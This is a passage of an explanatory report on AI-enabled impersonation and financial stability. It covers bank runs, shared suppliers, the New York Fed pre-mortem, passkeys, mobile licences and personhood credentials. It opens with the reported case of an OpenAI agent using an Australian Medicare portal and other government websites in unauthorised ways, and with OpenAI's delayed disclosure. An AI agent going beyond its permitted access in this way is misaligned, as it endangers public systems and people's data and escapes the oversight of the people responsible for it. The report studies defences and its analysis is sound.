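For that reason, some researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the website's own archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. But OpenAI said in its email, which became public later, that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. Both accounts can be right, because the agent could have used the guest entrance and then done things that guests were not supposed to do. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that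 its models had used government websites in unauthorised ways. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote, and outsiders cannot settle the details without them.

The delay in reporting the breach is easier to establish. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

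Australia's own agencies have also been slow to report data breaches. An audit found that Services Australia had reported 71% of its notifiable breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. This suggests that a faster warning from OpenAI would have solved only part of the problem, though it doesn't excuse the company.

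Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported in November that Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable". He described its direct implications as minor but said a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had accessed data on some US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

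An impersonator took much more in an older Medicare fraud. A Melbourne resident used stolen provider credentials to lodge more than 1,800 false claims in the names of 20 doctors and 147 patients, according to Shorten's ministerial statement, *Jailtime after record $7.5m Medicare fraud bust*. Medicare's systems accepted the thief as a series of real doctors, so the thief was able to collect A$7.5 million in about six months, ending in December 2022, with the claims spread across hundreds of bank accounts.

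### When other institutions rely on the state

Banks rely on government records to identify their customers. When a bank checks a driving licence against the official record, it assumes that the licensing office issued the licence to the right person. If the office issued it to an impostor, the record and the photograph will both match the impostor, who will pass the bank's check.

One mistake can therefore spread to many places. Suppose a licensing office issues a million licences a year and one in 10,000 goes to an impostor. If each of those 100 impostors opens accounts at five banks, there will be 500 false accounts, even though no bank made an error of its own. False student loans also spread. Once a loan appears in the victim's credit history, a lender with no connection to the college may refuse her a mortgage.

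Institutions can also end up relying on one another's checks. A benefit agency may accept a claimant's bank account as evidence of identity, on the assumption that the bank identified its holder. If the bank relied on the claimant's driving licence, three institutions have accepted the claimant, but only the licensing office has examined who the person is. Digital identity documents would not change this, since they would carry whatever the issuing office had decided.

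Governments have a strong reason to put the strictest checks where they issue documents, rather than repeat weaker ones at every bank and benefit office, because a mistake at that stage spreads to the institutions that rely on the document. But wrongful refusals spread too. Someone who can't get a licence may be unable to open a bank account, and then has nowhere to receive a benefit. If the licensing office wrongly refused 1% of a million applicants, 10,000 people would be denied a licence and could lose access to banking and benefits as well.

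An issuing office can reduce that harm by giving people more than one way to prove who they are, without accepting weaker evidence. An applicant whose birth certificate burned in a house fire could come in person with someone who has known her for years and whose own identity the office has already confirmed. An in-person interview costs more than an online form, but an AI agent can't attend one, so thieves can't easily overwhelm the office with false applications. The office also needs a way to tell banks and agencies when it withdraws a document it issued by mistake, because otherwise they will keep accepting it.

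## How could impersonation become a systemic crisis?

Suppose thieves impersonate a million bank customers and steal $1,000 from each. If the $1 billion loss falls evenly on 4,000 banks, each loses $250,000 and stays open. If it all falls on one bank with $800 million of capital, that bank fails. If that bank also sends payments for 300 smaller banks, even those banks' customers who had nothing stolen may be unable to pay wages or rent.

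The size of a theft matters less to the financial system than where the loss falls and how everyone else reacts. Impersonation could lead to a systemic crisis in four ways: a supplier that many banks share could fail, depositors could rush to withdraw their money, banks could close their remote channels, or disputed records could stop payments between banks.

### One supplier, many banks

Banks often buy the software that checks documents, faces or logins from the same companies. If one bank accepts a forged licence, the supplier's other clients will probably accept it too, and an attacker's AI agents can apply to all of them on the same night. When the banks discover the false accounts, they have to switch off the check, and any bank without a substitute then turns away real customers too.

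Suppose 40 banks each have a 1% chance per year of a serious flaw in their identity checks. If the banks run separate checks and the flaws are unrelated, two or more banks will have a flaw in about 6% of years, and ten or more will practically never have one in the same year. If all 40 use one supplier with the same 1% chance, they will all have the flaw at once about once a century. The average is 0.4 flawed banks a year in both cases, so a supervisor who examined one bank at a time would see no difference.

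Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) point out in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* that a shared specialist supplier may still protect small banks better than they could protect themselves. But each client has less reason to monitor a shared supplier, because a client that checks would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with the others.

This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows computers, and someone had to repair each one by hand. Cecchetti and colleagues use the case to illustrate what happens when a critical service has few substitutes.

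The best evidence from banking comes from *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022), which studies a real cyberattack on an unnamed technology supplier. The supplier took its systems offline to limit the damage, so more than 50 of its clients lost their usual way to send money over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. The value of the payments they sent fell by about half on the first day, and would have fallen by nearly 61% if the Federal Reserve had not kept Fedwire open late.

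Banks that had no dealings with the supplier then received less money than they expected and risked running short. Smaller ones borrowed from the Federal Reserve, larger ones from other banks, and a few very large ones used their own reserves. They all made their payments, so the disruption spread no further. In a later version of the study, *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) found that backup plans at the banks and the supplier had cut the effect by more than half.

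Kotidis and Schreft estimate that the disruption could have been much larger if the attack had hit a more dominant supplier or bigger banks. Chang, Dice and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* that a catastrophic event at a shared supplier could cost up to about 60 times as much as a routine incident, mostly because of interrupted business. A failure at an identity supplier might cause less disruption than one at a payments supplier, since scheduled payments could continue while customers were unable to log in.

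### How a rumour can ruin a sound bank

Depositors can bring down a bank even if all its software works. A bank promises to repay deposits on demand but lends most of the money for years, so it can't repay everyone at once, as the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in 1983.

The following example simplifies their model. A bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each. It keeps $20,000 in cash and lends $80,000, which will grow to $84,000 in a year. If it has to sell loans today, buyers pay only 75 cents on the dollar. In a normal year 20 depositors need their money early, and the cash covers them. The other 80 wait and share the $84,000, so each receives $1,050.

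Now suppose 50 people withdraw. The bank pays 20 of them in cash and sells $40,000 of loans to raise the $30,000 it owes the other 30. Its remaining loans grow to $42,000, or $840 for each of the 50 people who waited.

| Depositors who withdraw today | What each of the others receives next year |
|---|---|
| 20 | $1,050 |
| 30 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $840 |
| 80 | Nothing |

Once more than 30 people withdraw, anyone who waits gets less than the $1,000 they could have had today. Even though the bank is sound, 11 worried people on top of the usual 20 are enough to make withdrawing the sensible choice for everyone else. If everyone withdraws, the bank can raise only $80,000, and the last 20 people in the queue get nothing.

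A false message can do damage even if most people see through it. A depositor who knows that a video of the bank's chief executive is a deepfake should still withdraw her money if she expects enough others to believe it. Even if the bank proves the video false, she may still expect them to withdraw.

Deposit insurance solves this problem by promising her $1,000 whatever the others do. She then gains nothing by running, and if everyone reasons the same way, the insurer never has to pay. But insurance has a limit, which in the United States is $250,000 per depositor at each bank for the usual types of account.

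Most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit. Its customers were largely technology companies and their investors, who knew one another and exchanged warnings quickly. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. The next day depositors withdrew $42 billion, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail, *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). In 2008 Washington Mutual, a much larger bank, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over ten days before regulators closed it.

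The bad news about Silicon Valley Bank was true, so the case is better evidence of how fast a run can go than of whether a lie can start one. Impersonators could spread false news by posing as a regulator and issuing a statement, or by using hundreds of Sybil accounts to complain that withdrawals had stopped. A visible theft would make such claims more believable. Eisenbach and colleagues note that rumours of an attack on an unidentified bank can lead people to withdraw from banks that nobody has attacked, so the false message need not name a bank.

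Customers' own agents could make a bank run faster. An agent told to keep a company's cash safe might read a false report about the bank and move the money within seconds, while the finance director is asleep. If many agents run on the same few models, they might all misjudge the report in the same way. Most approved agents today can only view bank accounts, so this is a future risk.

### The rumour study

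In February 2025 two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper Communications, used AI to create false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that money in banks wasn't safe. They showed the material to people in Britain and asked them whether they would move their money (ABA Banking Journal, *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks*, 2025).

Tech Monitor reported that 33.6% of the 500 people polled said they were extremely likely to move their money, and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely. The firms projected that every £10 spent on targeted adverts could move up to £1 million of deposits, and that 1,000 adverts could lead at least 405 people to move their money.

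These projections assume that people do what they say they would do, which is doubtful. Answering "extremely likely" takes little effort, whereas moving a main bank account means redirecting wages and bill payments. The respondents also saw the material because researchers showed it to them. Most people scroll past adverts, and someone worried enough to act might first check the news or ask the bank. A larger sample wouldn't fix the problem of asking people to predict their own behaviour, and the sampling error on 60.8% is already only about four percentage points.

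British deposit insurance covered £85,000 per person at each bank at the time, so most households had no financial reason to join a bank run. Some people may not have known this or may have feared a long wait for their money. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the study as a hazard rather than an incident because the study describes no actual run.

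In the example above, a rumour needs to move only 11 (14%) of the 80 people who would normally wait. If 60.8% of the 80 said they would probably move their money, fewer than one in four of the people who said so would have to follow through, though the study can't show whether they would.

Rumours have alarmed bank customers before. In May 2019 false WhatsApp messages about Metro Bank led customers to queue at branches in west London, some of them to empty safe-deposit boxes. The bank denied the rumours and raised £375 million from investors within days. In June 2014 messages urged Bulgarians to take their money out of First Investment Bank, and depositors withdrew about €400 million in one day. The state arranged emergency lending, and the bank survived. In both cases people had recent reasons to worry, because Metro Bank had admitted a serious accounting error and another large Bulgarian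 bank had collapsed a week earlier. People wrote and spread those messages without generative AI, so AI mainly makes such attempts easier to repeat.

### When banks stop trusting instructions

Banks could also cause a crisis by defending themselves, even if thieves have taken very little. Suppose a bank finds that agents have sent payments from several hundred genuine accounts, with correct passwords and codes. It can't tell how many other instructions are false, so it closes its app and phone line. Customers can't pay their suppliers, who then can't pay theirs. Other banks suspect the same attack and close their apps and phone lines too.

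A bank could instead stay open and phone customers to confirm only its largest payments, which usually account for most of the money. This would protect the financial system much better than it would protect a household whose rent was due.

Kotidis and Schreft observe that the response to a cyberattack can cause more disruption than the intruder does, as when the supplier in their study took its own systems offline. Such a response may still be right, because a bank that kept all its channels open might send far more money to thieves.

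How far the closures spread would depend on trust. In their advisory report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti and colleagues divide trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. A customer who trusts an adviser believes that the adviser is competent, means well and acts on acceptable principles. People who trust an AI system in the same way may be right only about its competence, and perhaps only for some tasks.

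Research reviewed by Cecchetti and colleagues suggests that people are slower to trust algorithms than to trust other people, but that once they do, they tend to follow algorithms blindly and check them less. They also lose trust in algorithms faster and forgive their errors less readily. Cecchetti and colleagues see this combination as dangerous because many institutions may come to rely on a system during quiet years, then abandon it all at once after a visible mistake.

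They connect this with what economists call information sensitivity. Normally, a depositor doesn't study her bank's loans, because she takes it for granted that a dollar on deposit is worth a dollar. If something makes her doubt this, she suddenly wants information she can't easily get, and the safest course is to withdraw her money. Banks similarly act on a correct login without asking who is behind it. A large impersonation scandal could make them suddenly stop trusting logins.

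The comparison is only suggestive, because much of the research is about people who receive advice or decisions from algorithms, and a bank's security team may react more calmly to a fault than an ordinary user would. Banks also have a reason to reopen quickly, since they lose customers while closed.

### When nobody agrees what the records mean

Suppose a bank sends $30 billion of payments in a day, and customers later say they never authorised 1% of them by value. If the bank can show which payments were genuine, it loses at most $300 million. If it can't, customers who did authorise their payments may deny them too, and the bank won't know how much it owes. Other banks won't know either, so they may refuse to lend to it.

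Settlement finality establishes that the receiving bank has the money, but not whether the sending bank must reimburse its customer or whether the receiving bank should have frozen the account. Courts can take years to decide such questions. A bank that might lose every case would be reluctant to send more payments until it had checked its records.

Eisenbach and colleagues distinguish attacks on data integrity, which make data inaccurate, from attacks on availability, which block access to it. They expect integrity attacks to create legal uncertainty that could greatly lengthen the recovery. A bank that loses access to its records can restore the previous day's backup and continue. But if agents had been making false payments for six weeks, that backup would include those payments too.

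The closest historical case is a 1985 software failure at the Bank of New York, which damaged the database that showed who should receive its payments. Kotidis and Schreft recount that the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open for the bank until 2:15 the next morning, then lent it an unusually large amount. The staff knew that the database was wrong and that nobody was trying to deceive them, knowledge they would not have during an attack by impersonators.

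*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) describes a more severe scenario from the British government's risk register, in which an attack overwrites data across the financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who doubted their balances might start a bank run. But the attackers in this scenario destroy data, which is far harder than impersonating customers.

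### The New York Fed's "pre-mortem"

Eisenbach and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated how far a halt in payments could spread. They called the study a pre-mortem because it examines a disaster that has not happened. Using the actual Fedwire payments for every business day of 2018, which averaged about $2.8 trillion a day, they examined what would have changed if one bank had been unable to send any payments.

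In the model, the attacked bank can't send money for a full day but still receives it, because Fedwire credits the account automatically, so it drains money from the other banks. The other banks make the same payments they actually made that day. The economists then calculate how much each bank would have had at the Federal Reserve that evening. They count a bank as impaired if this amount is unusually low for that bank, meaning more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

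The five most active banks sent almost half of all payments by value. When the economists simulated stopping one of these five, 6% of the institutions in the network became impaired on average. The impaired institutions included some of the largest and held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The published version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), estimates that share at 31%.

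The economists also ran a version in which a bank reacts by stopping payments for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceed its incoming ones by more than at any moment in 2018. This barely increases the number of impaired banks, because those that stop paying keep their own money. But the unmade payments can exceed 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. Even without the attacked bank's own payments, they average about three quarters of daily GDP.

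Two other scenarios are closer to the case of a shared supplier. In one, the economists stopped all the clients of a real supplier to large and medium-sized banks, and banks holding an average of 60% of assets became impaired. In the other, they looked for groups of small US banks that could together impair one of the five largest banks. They found such groups on 23 of the 250 days, and on those days an average of 24 small banks was enough.

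An impaired bank may still be solvent, with billions of dollars and the ability to borrow more, and the main scenario includes no emergency lending. If the missing payments became permanent losses, for instance because a bank's records were beyond repair, the economists estimate that the impaired bank at the 95th percentile would lose 37% of its core capital, a large loss but not enough to bankrupt it.

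The model assumes the halt in payments and does not estimate its likelihood. The table compares the model's assumptions with what impersonators could achieve.

| Assumption in the model | Would an impersonation attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| A very large bank sends nothing for a day | Only if the bank stops its own payments because it doubts its instructions or records |
| The bank still receives money | Yes |
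| Other banks carry on paying it | Probably at first, because false instructions look normal; less likely once the news spreads |
| All clients of one supplier stop together | Possibly, if they share an identity check and have no other way to approve payments |
| The attacker can pick a busy day | Yes, since many busy days are predictable |

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. Theft from customers doesn't stop a bank from making payments, and a bank that closed its app could still send its own payments to other banks. These payments make up most of the value that banks fail to send in the hoarding scenario. The spillover estimates would therefore apply only if the impersonators made the bank doubt payments from its own trading and treasury staff, for example by taking over the logins of the people who approve those payments.

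### Official warnings

In a December 2025 report, Cecchetti and colleagues identify which features of AI could worsen each of the five sources of systemic risk in finance. The difficulty of monitoring AI could worsen all five. They link malicious use to three: liquidity mismatches, common exposures and interconnectedness. In one example, a criminal uses AI to persuade many investors to take the same position, then bets against them.

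They also warn that AI could help people hide their activities, and compare this with AIG, the insurer whose counterparties rushed to close their positions in 2008 when they learned how exposed it was. Sybil identities could create a similar problem. If ten banks each lend $50 million to what look like unrelated companies, and one party controls them all, the banks share a $500 million exposure that none of them can see.

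The report describes how AI could cause harm but doesn't estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. Cecchetti and colleagues say their comparison doesn't measure intensity, so a feature that worsens two sources of risk could be more dangerous than one that worsens four. They also attribute the dangers to how firms and people choose to use AI rather than to the technology itself.

In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. A press release from the Financial Stability Board (2026) says "the most immediate concern" among the risks from the most advanced AI models is their effect on cyber risk. Martin's article goes further than the press release by presenting this as the most immediate concern for the whole financial system. Bailey also warned of a disorderly fall in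 markets, citing fragile government debt, private credit and high share prices.

Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", Martin reported. This resembles the case of a failed supplier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, the letter says that cyber risk could undermine confidence across markets, especially because a few suppliers serve so many firms. The concern is mainly AI that finds and exploits software flaws. Impersonation is one way into a system, but the letter is weak evidence that it alone could cause a crisis.

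The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption, as Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which authorities coordinate responses to several cyber incidents at once. Bailey leads both institutions, so their warnings are not independent.

### Why it may never happen

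Fraud losses are small compared with what banks can absorb. Americans reported a little over $20 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, while US banks hold more than $2 trillion of capital. Even the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $148 billion for all online crime is about 7% of that capital, and victims bear much of the loss themselves. Fraud losses would have to be many times larger to make the banking system insolvent.

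Deposit insurance covers most depositors in full, so they have little reason to run. Central banks can lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash, as the Federal Reserve did after the attack on the technology supplier. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US government also guaranteed its deposits above the insurance limit.

An attack can weaken depositors' reason to run on a bank. Eisenbach and colleagues note that if the bank's payment system is down, nobody can withdraw first, so there is less to gain by hurrying. Depositors may still withdraw from parts of the bank that work, or from other banks.

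Criminals who want money need the financial system to function. A thief who steals $8 million in transfers has to move it through banks that are open and spend it in a currency that people accept. A hostile government might be willing to disrupt that system.

The historical record supports the sceptics too. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee wrote in *When It Rains, It Pours* (January 2025) that no cyberattack had yet triggered a systemic event. The official warnings of 2026 also describe such a crisis only as a possibility. Impersonation by AI agents, a narrower and newer threat than cyberattacks in general, has therefore not caused one so far either. But agents capable of long deceptions have existed for only a short time, so we can learn less from their record than from decades of experience with ordinary fraud.

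As the sceptics say, stolen money alone is very unlikely to bring down the system. Their case is weaker when banks can't tell which instructions or records are genuine. Even if a central bank lends a bank $20 billion overnight, the bank still won't know which of yesterday's payments its customers wanted. Insurers also need reliable records to know whom to pay. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore expect lending and capital rules to work less well against cyberattacks than in ordinary crises, and suggest that authorities might have to close banks temporarily while they repair their systems.

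### What would have to go wrong together

Impersonation would probably become a systemic crisis only if it disabled a service that many banks share or stopped one of the few banks that dominate payments. The disruption would also have to outlast the backup plans. In *When It Rains, It Pours*, other banks' shortfall grows from $160 billion to about $1.5 trillion if an attack on a large bank lasts five days instead of one. Impersonation could plausibly cause a long disruption if false instructions mixed with genuine ones for weeks before anyone noticed.

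Banks would already have to be vulnerable, for example because of hidden losses or many uninsured depositors. Markets might be under strain too. The same study estimates that in late February and early March 2020, when the pandemic reached financial markets, an attack on a large bank would have done about 50% more damage than in the rest of that year. The estimated damage began to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve supplied banks with large amounts of money.

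Finally, impersonation would become a systemic crisis only if the authorities responded too slowly or failed to convince people. In March 2023, a public guarantee helped calm depositors. In an impersonation crisis, people might see five videos of the central bank's governor, each with a different message, and not know which to believe.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four things has a 10% chance of happening during a serious attack. If they are unrelated, all four happen in one attack in 10,000. But they are probably related, because an attacker can wait for a bad week in the markets, and a long disruption exposes weak banks and wears down the public's patience. If the first still has a 10% chance, but each of the others becomes 50% likely once the earlier ones have occurred, all four happen in one attack in 80.

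Authorities can reduce these links even if they can't prevent every attack. A bank that has practised approving its largest payments without its usual supplier can keep making them when the supplier fails. If a central bank has told the public in advance where it will publish emergency announcements, people can check a video there before they move their savings.

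## Can cryptographic credentials restore trust?

If five videos of a central bank governor appear with five different messages, viewers can identify the genuine one by its digital signature, provided the central bank has signed it. As with the signed mandates for card purchases, only the holder of the private key can sign, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger who copies the governor's face and voice perfectly still cannot produce a valid signature.

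### A signature in small numbers

RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, works the same way with tiny numbers as with the large ones used in practice. Suppose the central bank publishes 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps the number 7 secret. Software condenses the message into a hash, say 2. To sign, the bank raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature.

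Anyone can check the signature by raising 29 to the power of 3 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the hash. If a thief alters the message so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and the thief can't make a new one without the secret number 7.

The private key is secret only while nobody can work out that 33 is 3 × 11, because anyone who knows those two factors can calculate the key. A typical RSA key today uses a number of about 617 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one. Many newer systems use elliptic curves, which protect the private key with a different calculation and need much shorter keys. Both methods rely on the belief that a certain calculation is too hard to do.

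### Passkeys

A passkey applies this to logging in. When a customer sets one up, her phone creates a new pair of keys for that bank alone and sends the bank the public one. At each login the bank sends a random number, she unlocks the phone with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the phone signs the number. Her fingerprint never leaves the phone. An attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier login, because the bank sends a different number each time.

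Passkeys also protect against most fake websites. The browser includes the site's address in what the phone signs, so the real bank rejects a signature made for a lookalike address. Scammers also can't persuade a customer to read out a passkey code, as they can with a texted code, because passkeys don't use one.

More than 500 million Amazon customers have enabled passkeys, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard. That figure overstates the protection, because a customer with a passkey may still have a password, and a thief will use whichever is easier. Many passkeys also sync between devices through an Apple, Google or similar account, which helps people who lose a phone but makes that account worth attacking.

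NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* address both problems. At the middle of their three security levels, a service must offer at least one login method that resists phishing. At the highest level, the private key must be impossible to copy off the device, which rules out synced passkeys.

### Driving licences and wallets

A mobile driving licence uses the state's digital signature, instead of a hologram, to show that it is genuine. An image generator can imitate a plastic licence, but it can't produce that signature. The state's licensing office signs hashes of the holder's details, along with a public key that belongs to the holder's phone. When a bank asks for the holder's name and date of birth, the phone reveals only those, and the bank checks them against the signed hashes. The phone then signs a fresh number to show that it is the device the state issued the licence to.

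By late 2025, about 20 US states and territories offered a cryptographic identity credential. CFOtech attributes the limited progress to a shortage of money and staff in the states. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member country to offer at least one digital identity wallet, an app that holds signed identity data and other documents, by the end of 2026. Banks and other large firms that must use strong authentication have about a year longer before they have to accept the wallets. Residents are free not to use them, so a country can meet its deadline without wide adoption.

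Until most people carry signed documents, remote checks will depend on photographs and video. NIST's guidelines call for identity services to look for signs that an image came from a file or a fake camera program, and to analyse submitted media for traces of forgery. These controls are worth having, but better face forgeries will make them less effective without weakening signature checks.

### What the US financial sector asked for

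In March 2026 the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US Treasury on security, published the bank experts' two papers on AI and identity fraud. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026), the first paper, for banks, groups its ten kinds of attack under three headings and includes a maturity model, which lays out steps for institutions at each level of sophistication. Small banks need this guidance most, since many lack the staff to build such defences or don't know where to begin.

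The second paper has 20 recommendations for policymakers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partnership to help financial services firms address gen AI-related cyber risks*, by two people from the coalition that co-chaired the work, gives two reasons for involving government. The first is that banks hesitate to adopt passkeys and mobile licences because regulators have not made clear that these satisfy existing rules. The second is that only government agencies can issue authoritative identity documents, most of which have no digital version.

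Several recommendations therefore concern access to official records. Help Net Security's *Financial groups lay out a plan to fight AI identity attacks* (2026) includes a proposal to expand a Social Security Administration service that confirms whether a name, number and date of birth match, which now serves only some credit-related businesses. The paper also proposes a digital passport, grants to states, and in-person identity checks at post offices. The post office checks, which software can't attend, may be the most useful of these for people without a suitable phone.

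Treasury has since said it will issue guidance on using digital credentials to identify new customers, and a bill in Congress would fund state programmes. Some members of the Better Identity Coalition, one of the co-chairs, sell identity products, including Apple, Google, Okta and the large credit bureaus. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but the paper's figures should be read with caution. It cites a Deloitte projection that starts from $12.3 billion of AI-enabled fraud in the United States in 2023. The FBI linked $893 million of reported losses to AI in 2025, about a fourteenth as much.

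### Proving to be someone without saying who

Identity documents are a poor fit when a service only needs to know that each participant is a different person. A worker who comments anonymously on a safety rule shouldn't have to show her licence, but the agency would like to know that her comment isn't one of 7 million from the same student. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for her to prove that she is a distinct person while staying anonymous.

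The proposed credentials must meet two requirements. First, an issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential. Second, nobody must be able to trace where a person uses it or link their activity across services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

One design works as follows. The worker visits an issuer, which confirms that she is a person who has not enrolled before. Her phone generates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it. When she uses a website, the phone computes

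pseudonym = hash(secret, name of website).

The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the website check that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret without seeing the secret. If she returns, she gets the same pseudonym, so the site can count her once. Another site receives a different pseudonym, and neither site can tell that the two pseudonyms belong to one person.

The issuer acts as the central authority that Douceur found necessary to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. When Adler and colleagues wrote, AI could not pass as a human in person or break the best cryptography, and they rely on both limits.

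An estimated 800 million or more people have no official proof of identity, so a credential based on existing documents would exclude many of those who are already worst served. Enrolment by body scan avoids the need for documents but has met legal opposition. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans irises to stop people from enrolling twice. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete data in 2025.

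Surveillance could return even if the cryptography works. A website can require a personhood credential and then ask for a name and phone number as well. If most websites required the credential, people could no longer read or speak online without first getting one from an issuer.

Credential issuers would hold a great deal of power. An issuer could shut someone out of many services at once by refusing or cancelling a credential. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy protections would make these hard to find, because nobody could follow a credential from one site to the next. Requiring issuers to publish how many credentials they have issued would expose only gross fraud, such as issuing more credentials than there are residents.

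Competing issuers would limit any one issuer's power but make it harder to hold each person to one account. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers, and each issuer gives one credential to every person, one person can open five accounts.

The most important objection to personhood credentials, where AI agents are concerned, is that people can sell or lend them. If a credential sold for $20, someone who wanted 10,000 false comments would have to pay $200,000 instead of almost nothing, and would probably give up. A thief who expected $5,000 in student aid from each false identity would still pay. Personhood credentials therefore suit uses in which each extra identity is worth little, such as comments, reviews and free accounts. Agencies that pay out public money still need proof of who is claiming it.

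Tying the credential to a phone makes it harder to sell, but many people will want to lend theirs to an agent for good reasons, such as booking a doctor's appointment. The website can then verify that the account belongs to a person, but not that a person is using it.

### Naming the party behind an agent

A bank usually wants to be able to identify an agent that handles money. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information such as its safety certifications and past incidents. The identifier would also help an investigator find people to question or ask to shut the system down. They consider identifiers most warranted where an AI system can have a large effect, such as in financial transactions.

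*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds the customer's permission to an agent's credentials. The proposal extends the login standards that already connect budgeting apps to banks, and uses three signed tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what the user allows the agent to do. A bank that receives all three can see which agent is calling, for whom and within what limits. Signed mandates for card purchases use a similar idea.

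| Credential | What a valid check shows | Whether it names anyone | Likeliest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | The device or account enrolled earlier is logging in | No, but the bank already knows the customer | Account recovery |
| Mobile licence or EU wallet | An authority certified these details for this device | As far as the holder agrees to share | An impostor at the issuing office |
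| Personhood credential | A distinct person enrolled with the issuer | No | Renting or buying one |
| Agent identifier | Which agent this is and who answers for it | Yes, the responsible party | An agent that carries none |
| Delegation token | The user gave this agent these permissions | Yes, user and agent | A permission that is too broad |

A criminal's agent has no reason to carry an identifier. A missing identifier helps a bank spot criminals only once nearly all honest agents carry one, so the first banks to require them would mostly turn away honest customers' agents. An identifier can also name a shell company with no assets, so an investigator could trace a theft to the company that is formally responsible and still recover nothing from it.

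### Control of a key is not consent

All these credentials show that a person or program used a key, but not that the owner wanted the result. A husband who knows the PIN to his wife's phone can sign as her, and so can a thief who watched her type it. A scam victim who believes she is moving her savings to safety also produces a valid signature. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* quotes fraud-detection vendors that want banks to judge intent continuously after login. The vendors have a commercial interest in this, but they are right that a login check doesn't reveal intent.

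The protection a credential gives also depends on what its key signs. In an ordinary passkey login, the key signs a random number and a web address. If malicious software on the customer's computer changes the payee after she logs in, her signature doesn't cover the change. The bank can fix this by having her phone display the payee and the amount and sign both, but the fix still depends on her reading the screen.

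The larger weakness is that people lose their keys. ISACA's *Future-proof access* calls lost or forgotten keys the most common friction point and advises organisations to design the recovery process before issuing keys. If recovery relies on a selfie or a conversation with a support assistant, a thief can get in without the passkey, much as thieves took over Instagram accounts through Meta's recovery tool.

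Suppose all of a bank's customers use passkeys, but its account recovery process wrongly accepts one impostor in 100. Thieves can request recovery for any customer, even one who still has her phone. If they do this for 50,000 customers, they will gain control of about 500 accounts without attacking any passkeys.

Before accepting a new key, the bank can send a notice to the phone already on file and wait two days, so a customer who still has her phone can object. A customer who really has lost her phone has to wait, unless she registered a second device in advance. This safeguard isn't available when a credential is first issued, because there is no existing key holder to notify, so an impostor who fools the licensing office gets a validly signed licence.

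### When the mathematics fails

Jeremy Grant, who coordinates the Better Identity Coalition, said deepfakes can't spoof public key cryptography, "yet at least", according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services*. He was right about deepfakes, but during 2026 AI systems became very good at finding flaws in the mathematics behind such cryptography.

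*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers that no production system used. Some older signatures are weak because their RSA keys are only 1,024 bits long, half the usual length. Anyone who factored the number in such a key could forge its owner's signatures. NIST stopped allowing new signatures with keys that short after 2013, so the danger is mainly to old equipment that nobody has replaced.

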